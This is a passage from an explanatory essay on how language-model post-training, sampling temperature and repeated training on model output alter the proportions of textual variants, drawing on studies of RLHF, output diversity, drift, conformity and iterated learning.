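The formula in the study exponentiates the probabilities divided by T, whereas ordinary temperature sampling exponentiates the scores divided by T. For a 60/40 split, the study's formula gives the more probable move 55% at T = 1 and about 60% at T = 0.5, so it would not reproduce the model's own distribution at T = 1. This does not affect the main theorem, which concerns temperatures close to zero, where both formulas select the most probable move. The description of the experiments treats T = 1 as the original distribution, which matches the ordinary method.

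The same study found that lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. Slocum and colleagues later applied the idea to human ratings. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in one widely used dataset, and much of this disagreement may be random error. If so, giving the majority some extra weight could remove noise, as a vote does. But if 60% of good solutions to geometry problems use one method and 40% use another, always choosing the first method will fail on problems that require the second.

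### How training amplifies raters' majorities

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns scores that predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. Direct preference optimisation has the same objective but doesn't use a separate reward model.

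The usual reward model sets the difference between two scores equal to ln[r/(1−r)], where r is the fraction of raters who prefer the first response. Substituting this into the target distribution given earlier yields

output odds = original odds × [r/(1−r)]^(1/β).

Slocum and colleagues prove an equivalent result. The penalty strength therefore acts as a temperature on the raters' votes. The table shows the target share of A when the original model gives A and B equal probability.

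| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. In that range, a preference held by a small majority of raters can appear in nearly all of the model's outputs.

The raters' majority can differ from the corpus majority. Suppose A makes up 70% of the corpus but 55% of raters prefer B. At β = 0.1, A's target share falls to 24%. This training is strongly conformist relative to the raters, but it has a content bias relative to the corpus, because it favours whatever the raters prefer, regardless of how common that is in the corpus.

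Slocum and colleagues expect training to remove harmless variety too, such as the choice between two synonyms when raters have no strong preference. Whether it does depends on how evenly the raters split. If the split is exactly even, the two words get equal rewards, and GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the target then keeps the words' original ratio at any β. But a split of 51% to 49%, which could easily arise by chance in a limited sample of ratings, removes most of the variety at β = 0.01.

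### A preference for familiar text

Training would favour corpus majorities directly if raters preferred common text for being common. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that they do, and call this typicality bias. They model the reward as a response's true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Among equally useful responses, the target distribution is then proportional to

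(base probability)^(1 + α/β).

This is the flexible conformity rule, now built into the model. An exponent of 1.5 has the same effect as sampling the base model at T = 2/3. If the developer also lowers the sampling temperature, the effects multiply, so a model with an exponent of 1.5 sampled at T = 0.75 behaves like the base model with an exponent of 2.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias with 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. The response with the higher per-token probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A one-standard-deviation increase in typicality raised the odds of being judged more helpful by 42% to 47%. Equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, which may explain some of this preference.

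Putting α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 into the formula gives an exponent of 6.7, which would turn a 60% share into 94%. But the estimate of α uses the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. For two 100-token responses, the whole-response α would be a hundredth as large, and the exponent would be about 1.06. With β = 0.01, the exponent would be 1.57, enough to raise 60% to 65%. The ratings are good evidence that the bias exists, but they do not establish that it is strong enough to explain most of the lost variety.

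Training without a penalty can also make a model favour one of several equally rewarded options. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) analyses a simplified model that chooses among a fixed set of options, several of them equally good. Under two common reinforcement-learning methods with sufficiently small steps, the model eventually puts all its probability on one option. Options that are already more probable have a larger expected gain, so early leads tend to grow. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that variety keeps declining without the penalty. Adding the penalty preserves some of the base model's variety but lowers accuracy on the training problems.

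*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, not to exploring too few alternatives. These theoretical results describe where training eventually leads, and developers may stop long before then.

### How much variety post-trained models lose

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through three post-training routes. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

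| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The largest drop in variety came from supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. The Think model learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. A proportional learner would lose variety on such uniform data, so conformist learning isn't needed to explain the drop. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered some variety when it trained on responses from a wider range of sources.

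Preference optimisation had a larger effect on the Instruct model, which still had more variety before that stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference optimisation reduced it. After post-training, the answers to 40% to 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test all had the same meaning for a given question. The Olmo results suggest that the training data help determine which stage reduces diversity.

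The reinforcement-learning stage for Think had no penalty for moving away from the earlier model, yet diversity rose slightly. This is consistent with the theorem about eventual collapse, since training stopped after a limited number of steps, but it shows that the theorem is a poor guide to what a single short stage will do.

Post-training reduced the variety of meaning in the Olmo models' responses more than the variety of wording. The effective number of distinct responses among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, while the variety of words stayed stable or rose. On story prompts, the Think model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Lowering the temperature would not normally have this effect, because it also makes the wording more uniform.

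Some of the lost variety consisted of errors. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct responses, 38% of the decline remained on a programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions. The post-trained models' stories were less varied, but an AI judge preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time. All the models ran at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p sampling, so the base model's output was already more concentrated than the distribution it had learned.

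These diversity scores do not show whether the surviving responses were the most common ones in the corpus. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) provide evidence in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that the surviving responses need not be the most common. They trained models to favour one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. Early in the first pass through the data, the models came to favour the trained side on nearly all new questions, even if they had originally leaned the other way. The training examples were one-sided, so a proportional learner would also have come to favour that side.

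The trained models also became worse at expressing the other side when instructed, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. A proportional learner should keep separate frequencies for separate contexts, so this loss is more serious than a change in the default answer. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the ability and mostly preserved the new default.

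### Keeping or restoring the original proportions

If post-training had only raised every probability to a power, sampling at a temperature equal to that power would undo the change for single-token choices. Longer text is harder to repair this way. Slocum and colleagues show stories from a preference-trained model that break down into fragments of computer code and non-words at T = 1.4. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that a loss of variety persisted even at high temperatures, and traced part of it to the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

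A different prompt can recover some of the variety without changing the model. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for several responses and a probability for each, then drawing one according to those probabilities. For the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, diversity fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after preference optimisation, but was about 15% with this method.

In a small test, *Verbalized Sampling* had two models name a US state and compared their answers with the states' shares in RedPajama, a large public web corpus. The table gives the KL divergence from those shares, so lower values mean a closer match.

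| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Name one state, repeated 50 times | 0.542 | 0.759 |
| List all the states | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| List all the states with probabilities | 0.139 | 0.150 |

The models had therefore kept usable information about frequencies that their direct answers did not reflect. But RedPajama is only a stand-in for their own training text, and a model's stated probabilities are estimates it writes out, not the probabilities it samples from.

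Asking for probabilities may add little if the aim is only to get many different answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this method performed about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. The two findings are compatible because a plain list can include every state but gives California and Wyoming equal weight.

Changing the training objective can also preserve variety, although each method aims at different proportions. Slocum and colleagues split the usual penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety with strength α and one that keeps responses plausible under the original model with strength β. The target odds become

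(original odds)^(β/α) × [r/(1−r)]^(1/α).

At α = 1, an 80/20 split among raters stays 80/20 if the original model was evenly divided. With β = 0.1, a 70/30 split in the original model has almost no influence, so the output is proportional to the raters' preferences rather than to the corpus. In practice, the method worked best at settings between this one and standard training.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the rewards so that every response above a quality threshold has the same target probability. Two good answers with original shares of 60% and 40% would both move to 50%. This protects the minority answer but makes the transmission curve flat, since a good answer's original frequency no longer affects its target probability.

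*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they should match, and that supervised fine-tuning can bring variety closer to the target whether the model starts out too varied or too uniform. Dierking and colleagues' method rewards good responses while keeping the frequency of each viewpoint close to a distribution the developer chooses. In their experiments, it improved reward on one cultural dimension and moved the model's views on another closer to the chosen shares. A developer could use corpus shares as the target, but would first have to estimate them for each disputed question.

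## What proportional copying does over many generations of models

Text written by language models ends up on the web and then in the training data of later models. In the simplest case, each new model trains only on the output of the one before. If every model copies in exact proportion and generates text at a temperature of 1, a variant that starts with a 60% share has an expected share of 60% in every later generation. Its actual share drifts randomly because each generation learns from a finite sample. Errors and biases that hardly matter in one model can also accumulate over generations.

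### Drift

Riis studies the loop with n-gram models, which allow exact calculations. In the simplest case, a model ignores context and draws M words independently, using the frequencies in its training text. The next model trains on those M words alone. If a word has frequency p, its frequency in the new text has

mean p, variance p(1−p)/M, and a chance (1−p)^M of being zero.

Population geneticists call this the Wright–Fisher model and use it for genes that natural selection neither favours nor opposes. The random change in frequency is called drift.

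A word with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 appears once on average in a new text of 10,000 words, but the chance that it is missing is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. A plain n-gram model trained on that text gives a missing word zero probability, so the word can never return. In the other 63% of cases, the word appears 1.6 times on average, which keeps the overall mean at one. After ten generations, about 84% of such words have disappeared, and the survivors appear about six times each on average.

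The chance of losing a word depends almost entirely on its expected count. It is 0.7% for a word expected five times and less than 0.005% for a word expected ten times. In a very large corpus, therefore, only the rarest material is at much risk of loss.

The same formulas describe two competing variants, such as "color" and "colour", if M is the number of times either one occurs in the training text. Suppose "color" starts with 60% of those occurrences. With 10,000 occurrences per generation, its share typically moves by about 0.5 percentage points in one generation and 5 points in 100. With only 100 occurrences, it moves by about 5 points in one generation, and one spelling replaces the other after about 135 generations on average.

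Riis proves that a variant's chance of eventually taking over equals its starting share. If "color" starts at 60%, drift would therefore leave only "color" in 60% of lineages and only "colour" in the other 40%. Under conformist copying with a large corpus, "color" would take over in almost every lineage. A researcher who saw "color" take over in one lineage could not tell drift from conformity, so the test needs many lineages that start from the same corpus.

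Riis also ran the loop on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a model that predicts each word from the previous two. After 12 generations of complete replacement, 41% to 47% of the original vocabulary survived, but only about 17% to 21% of the distinct three-word sequences did. A sequence can vanish even if all its words survive. When a two-word context has been lost, the model predicts from a shorter one, which makes the prose more generic.

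In a small pilot, Riis added rare misspellings and other spelling variants to Austen's text. The loop removed many of them, along with rare words from the original. The share of the standard spellings also rose. Drift explains the loss of variants, but it leaves expected shares unchanged, so it doesn't explain a rise in the average share of the standard spellings. The rise may have been chance or a side effect of falling back on shorter contexts.

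Replacing only part of the text each generation slows drift. In Riis's theorem, the model keeps a random selection of words from the current text and redraws the rest. However small the replaced fraction, a word that fills k of the text's M positions still has a 1 − k/M chance of eventually disappearing. In the simulations that replaced half the text each generation, 81% to 84% of the vocabulary survived 12 generations, although the theorem implies that about 83% of the words that started with a single occurrence should have disappeared by then. The program may have kept the same passages every time, which would have protected every word in them.

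### Publication between generations

Riis's inheritance theorem applies the earlier result about corpus proportions to texts that other models and publishers have already shaped. A later model that minimises cross-entropy on these texts learns their next-word distribution, or the closest one it can represent, so it inherits the effects of earlier choices without having to repeat them.

The theorem requires a collection of texts because one long text can be unrepresentative. In the earlier example of two dialects, a passage that began in British English would mostly stay in British English, however long it was.

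Like a quality filter, selective publication can have a content bias that changes the proportions before the next model sees them. Let w_A and w_B be the chances that a text containing A or B gets published. If models produce A with probability p, its share of published text is

p·w_A / [p·w_A + (1−p)·w_B].

Each generation therefore multiplies the odds of A by w_A/w_B. Suppose A starts at 60%, and publishers accept every text with B but only 90% of those with A. B overtakes A in the fourth generation, and after 20 generations A is down to 15%.

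Publishers can also introduce conformity if they are more likely to accept more common variants. Even weak conformity eventually drives the initial majority to 100%, as *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* points out for an exponent of 1.1 in the flexible conformity rule. At that exponent, a 60% share rises to 74% in ten generations and 95% in 21. Sampling each generation's text at a temperature of about 0.91 would have the same effect.

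Greedy decoding removes a minority pattern in one generation. Riis shows that under greedy publication, two patterns can both persist only if they never compete in the same context. "Colour" after British text and "color" after American text could both survive, but a 70/30 split within one context would become 100/0.

Publication also affects structure that is too long for a model's context window. In the endlessly repeated sequence 0011, for example, 0 and 1 are equally likely to follow either digit, so a model whose context is only the previous digit produces random output. Riis proves that if agents publish text without applying a quality standard, the only stable corpora are those that such short-context models can reproduce. A standard that rewards longer structure can preserve it.

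Riis ran two matched simulations using five symbols and models that work with three-symbol sequences, and measured the KL divergence of the corpus's five-symbol blocks from what such a model would produce. The divergence fell almost to zero within 40 generations without a quality standard, but settled at 2.57 bits, out of a possible 4.64, with one. However, in the simulation with the standard, 80% of each new corpus came from a fixed distribution chosen in advance. The result therefore shows that a steady outside source can preserve long structure, which is easier than preserving it by filtering the models' own output.

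Filtering a model's own output can also have drawbacks. In another experiment on Conan Doyle's fiction, Riis favoured words from which the model could continue for several more steps without falling back on a shorter context. The text kept to familiar contexts for longer but became more repetitive.

### Copying errors

Suppose that each time a model copies a variant, there is a chance m that it produces the other one instead. If A has a share x, proportional copying gives

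x' = x(1−m) + (1−x)m = 1/2 + (1−2m)(x − 1/2).

The distance from an even split shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2m per generation. With m = 5%, a 95% majority falls to 90.5% after one generation, 66% after ten and 55% after twenty, and tends towards 50%.

This equation does not include corpus size. More text reduces drift, so the fall to 66% becomes easier to predict but no smaller. Learning from many sources averages out sampling noise, but it cannot correct errors that affect all the copies in the same way.

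Conformity can counteract these errors. Write y = 2x − 1 for A's lead over B. By the equation for the conformity coefficient D, conformist copying turns the lead into y[1 + D(1−y²)/2]. Errors then multiply it by 1 − 2m. The lead stays constant if

(1−2m)[1 + D(1−y²)/2] = 1,

which gives

y² = 1 − 4m / [D(1−2m)].

The right-hand side is positive only if

D > 4m / (1−2m).

Below this threshold, errors erase any majority, while above it the variant that starts ahead settles at a stable majority. For m = 5% the threshold is 0.22, and with D = 1 the majority settles at about 94%. The next table gives the long-run majority share for several error rates. It includes D = 0.38, the value for the students in Zürich who said they followed the majority.

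| Error rate m | Threshold for D | D = 0 | D = 0.38 | D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 50% | 97% | 99% |
| 5% | 0.22 | 50% | 82% | 94% |
| 10% | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| 15% | 0.86 | 50% | 50% | 69% |
| 20% | 1.33 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Even full conformity fails once the error rate reaches one in six, because D cannot exceed 1 with three demonstrators.

Bird song may be a natural case of conformity protecting a tradition. In *Cultural conformity generates extremely stable traditions in bird song*, Lachlan, Ratmann and Nowicki fitted models of cultural evolution to 615 recorded swamp sparrow repertoires and estimated that the birds learn syllables with a conformist bias and an error rate of 1.85%. If there were only two variants and errors at that rate switched one for the other, proportional copying would halve a majority's lead in about 18 generations, while copying with D =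 1 would hold the majority at 98%. Sparrows have many syllable types, so these figures are only an illustration.

### Inaccurate learners in an accurate population

The anthropologists Dan Sperber, Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer argued that people do not copy ideas accurately enough for copying to explain stable traditions, because a learner sees only behaviour and has to infer the idea behind it, often wrongly. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, accepted this premise for the sake of argument but showed that a population can accurately reproduce the proportions of ideas it holds even if its members often misread one another.

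In their model, a fraction q of the population holds idea A and the rest hold B. A learner observes n people and misreads each with probability u, so the chance of perceiving any one of them as holding A is

p = q(1−u) + (1−q)u.

The learner then adopts the idea that seems most common among the n people. If everyone holds A and each learner observes ten people with u = 20%, about 98% of the next generation also holds A. The population's error rate of 2% is a tenth of the rate for a single observation. A larger sample can make up for even less accurate observation. With 20 people and u = 30%, the population's error rate is about 3%.

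The majority rule does all this work. The table keeps u at 20% and changes only the learning rule, with ties broken at random.

| Learning rule | Share of A after one generation, starting from 100% | Long-run majority share |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one person at random | 80% | 50% |
| Adopt the majority of three | 90% | 50% |
| Adopt the majority of ten | 98% | 97% |

Learners who observed ten people, or ten million, and then copied A at the rate they perceived would produce the same result as the first row. Henrich and Boyd begin with the calculation for unbiased copying and agree that traditions would quickly disappear under it. Their argument for stable traditions therefore applies to conformist learners but not to proportional ones.

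The timing of errors also matters. In Henrich and Boyd's model, learners make mistakes while observing others, and the majority vote then removes most of the mistakes. In the previous table, learners make mistakes after choosing a variant, when no vote can correct them. With D = 1 and a 5% error rate, the long-run majority is 99% in the first case and 94% in the second. The threshold for keeping a majority is the same in both.

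A language model that copies in proportion lacks this protection, so it repeats an error as often as the error appears in its training text, no matter how many passages the text contains. A majority vote over sampled answers would restore the protection, but only against errors found in fewer than half the passages. Unpredictability may also limit some errors, since Krestnikov's larger models gave random errors less weight than their share of the training text.

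*What are cultural attractors?* describes a later consensus that a full account of cultural change needs both processes that preserve ideas and processes that transform them. Researchers still differ over which to emphasise.

### Errors that favour one variant

So far, copying errors have turned A into B as often as B into A. *Culture without copying or selection* distinguishes such random errors from convergent transformation, in which learners tend to change what they copy towards particular forms. Suppose A turns into B with probability u and B turns into A with probability v. Under proportional copying, A's share then tends towards v/(u+v), whatever its starting value. With u = 1% and v = 0.1%, a 95% share of A falls to 86% after ten generations and 38% after a hundred, and eventually approaches 9%.

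Thomas Morgan and Bill Thompson argued in 2020 that such biases can also undo conformist traditions. Earlier models had assumed that conformists know how common each variant is. Morgan and Thompson's learners estimate this by combining a limited number of observations with a prior belief that may favour one variant. Even a weak bias made conformity less able to sustain traditions, and in many cases unable to do so. Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, summarise the result as showing that conformity can maintain differences between groups only if there is no bias or if conformity is strong. They cite theoretical work suggesting that natural selection favours only moderate conformity.

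For example, suppose learners observe ten people, and their prior belief has the same effect as seeing one extra person do B. They then estimate A's share as 10/11 of its true value. If they copy in proportion to this estimate, A falls from 95% to 37% in ten generations, and eventually to zero.

Weak conformity does not prevent the loss. Under the flexible conformity rule, A disappears from any starting share if the exponent is below about 1.41. With an exponent of 2, A settles near 99% if it starts above 61% and disappears if it starts below that. Even strongly conformist learners therefore lose a 60% majority, because they underestimate its size. The supplement to *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* adds that A can never reach 100% while any bias against it remains.

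This is consistent with Henrich and Boyd's model, in which errors are equally likely in both directions. A majority vote corrects scattered errors but cannot reliably correct errors that all favour the same variant.

Selective copying can counteract the bias. In the supplement's model, people are more likely to observe those who do A because it pays better. If an A-user is r times as likely to be observed as a B-user, the calculation above gives A a stable share of

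(10r/11 − 1) / (r − 1),

provided r is more than 1.1. A stays in the majority if r is above about 1.22, even with no conformity. Publishers could have the same effect on a language model's training text by accepting A 22% more often than B.

Manning and colleagues find that groups can also preserve arbitrary differences by rewarding people who follow local norms or punishing those who do not. Copying successful people then favours the local custom, even if it has no other advantage.

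### Iterated learning

Linguists and cognitive scientists study such processes under the name "iterated learning". The tutorial chapter *Model 16* describes iterated learning as repeated transmission along a chain of learners. Each learner has prior beliefs about which languages are likely, hears sentences from the previous learner, and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule. It then adopts a language and produces sentences for the next learner.

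The outcome depends on how learners choose among languages. Tom Griffiths and Michael Kalish showed in 2007 that if each learner picks a language at random, with the probability its updated beliefs assign to that language, a chain of learners eventually produces each language as often as their prior beliefs predict. Simon Kirby and colleagues showed in the same year that if learners always choose the most probable language, a weak prior preference can have a strong effect on which languages the chain produces.

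Suppose there are two languages. Speakers of the first use word *a* 70% of the time and word *b* 30% of the time, and speakers of the second do the reverse. Each learner starts with a 51% prior probability that the language is the first one, then hears two words.

| How the learner chooses | First language's long-run share |
|---|---|
| At random, according to its updated beliefs | 51% |
| The likeliest language | 85% |

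A learner that chooses the most likely language adopts the second only after hearing *b* twice. If it hears one of each, the evidence is neutral, so it follows its slight prior preference for the first. The learner therefore adopts the first language 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²) when it learns from a speaker of the first, and 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²) when it learns from a speaker of the second. The first language's long-run share is 0.51/(0.51 + 0.09), or 85%.

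Any prior belief between just over 50% and about 84% gives the same 85% share, so we can infer little about the strength of the preference from the long-run share. If learners hear only one word, they choose the language in which that word is more common, and each language has a 50% share. Choosing the likeliest language can therefore either amplify a bias or hide it.

Maximum-likelihood training also selects the most likely hypothesis, but it isn't conformist when it learns a pair of variants, because the hypotheses are the possible frequencies of each variant. The most likely frequency is the variant's share of the training text. Selecting the most likely hypothesis has a conformist effect when a learner has to choose between whole languages.

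Prior beliefs about frequencies act like copying errors. Suppose a learner adds c imaginary observations of each variant to n real ones. Its estimate of A's share is

(nx + c) / (n + 2c),

which is the equation for copying errors with m = c/(n + 2c). With one imaginary observation of each variant and 18 real ones, m is 5%. With a million real observations, it is about one in a million.

The same applies when a model borrows from similar contexts. Suppose a context occurs 100 times in each generation's training text, and A has a 30% share there but 80% in the wider group. With the earlier pooling strength of k = 10, the first model raises the local share only to 34.5%. If each new model repeats the process and the group's share does not change, A becomes the local majority in the sixth generation. Repeated partial pooling can therefore eliminate a local custom even though each model changes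 the local share only slightly.

### Small human biases over generations

*The cognitive roots of regularization in language* (Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith, 2017) measured how people change frequencies in one generation, then calculated what would happen over many. Its 512 participants saw either objects being named with two invented words or marbles of two colours being drawn from containers. Some participants followed one object or container and others followed six. They saw ten examples for each object or container, in ratios from 5:5 to 10:0, and then produced ten of their own.

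Ferdinand and colleagues measured variation as entropy in bits. To estimate the long-run result, they used participants' responses to calculate the probability of moving from each ratio to every other, then applied these probabilities repeatedly.

| Task | Input | After one generation | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marbles, one container | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Marbles, six containers | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
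| Words, one object | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Words, six objects | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

People removed similar amounts of variation when they followed six containers of marbles and when they learned names for one object, but in the long run the marble task kept more than twice as much variation. The main reason seems to be that a language tended to stay uniform once one word had disappeared, since nobody who saw one word used in all ten examples ever produced the other.

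The exact long-run figure for one object depends on the small probability that Ferdinand and colleagues added to every possible change, including changes they never observed. Without it, the uniform states would have been permanent and the long-run variation would have been zero, making the contrast with the marble task even greater.

This loss of variation did not come from conformity. In the word tasks, the average share of the majority word barely changed. Most of the more uniform responses overused the majority word, but about a quarter overused the minority word, and these changes cancelled out on average. As in drift in a small population, the expected share stays the same while individual chains lose their variety.

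### Mixed sources and fresh human text

Real training corpora combine text from many models and people, whose biases may differ. *When extremists win* reports that in mixed populations, the learners with the most extreme biases often distort the outcome of iterated learning, so it matches neither any individual's behaviour nor the population average.

Proportional copiers are especially easy to sway because they do not pull the population towards any particular share. Suppose a fraction h of each generation's text comes from a source that always uses A at a fixed rate a, and proportional models write the rest. Then

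x' = (1−h)x + ha,

and A's share tends towards a, however small h is. If 10% of the text comes from a model that always writes A, a 40% share rises to 79% in ten generations and eventually to 100%.

A constant supply of human text keeps the proportions stable in the same way. Suppose 10% of each new corpus is human text with "color" at 60%, and the rest is a sample of model output containing 10,000 uses of either spelling. The share of "color" then stays around 60%, typically deviating by about one percentage point. Riis cites earlier studies in which accumulating real data prevented the collapse that repeated training on model output can cause.

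Fresh human text limits the buildup of copying errors but doesn't eliminate it. If models copy with a 5% error rate and the majority variant has a 95% share of human text, its long-run share of model output depends on how much fresh human text each corpus contains. That share is 50% with no fresh human text, 74% when it makes up a tenth of each corpus, and 91% when it makes up half.
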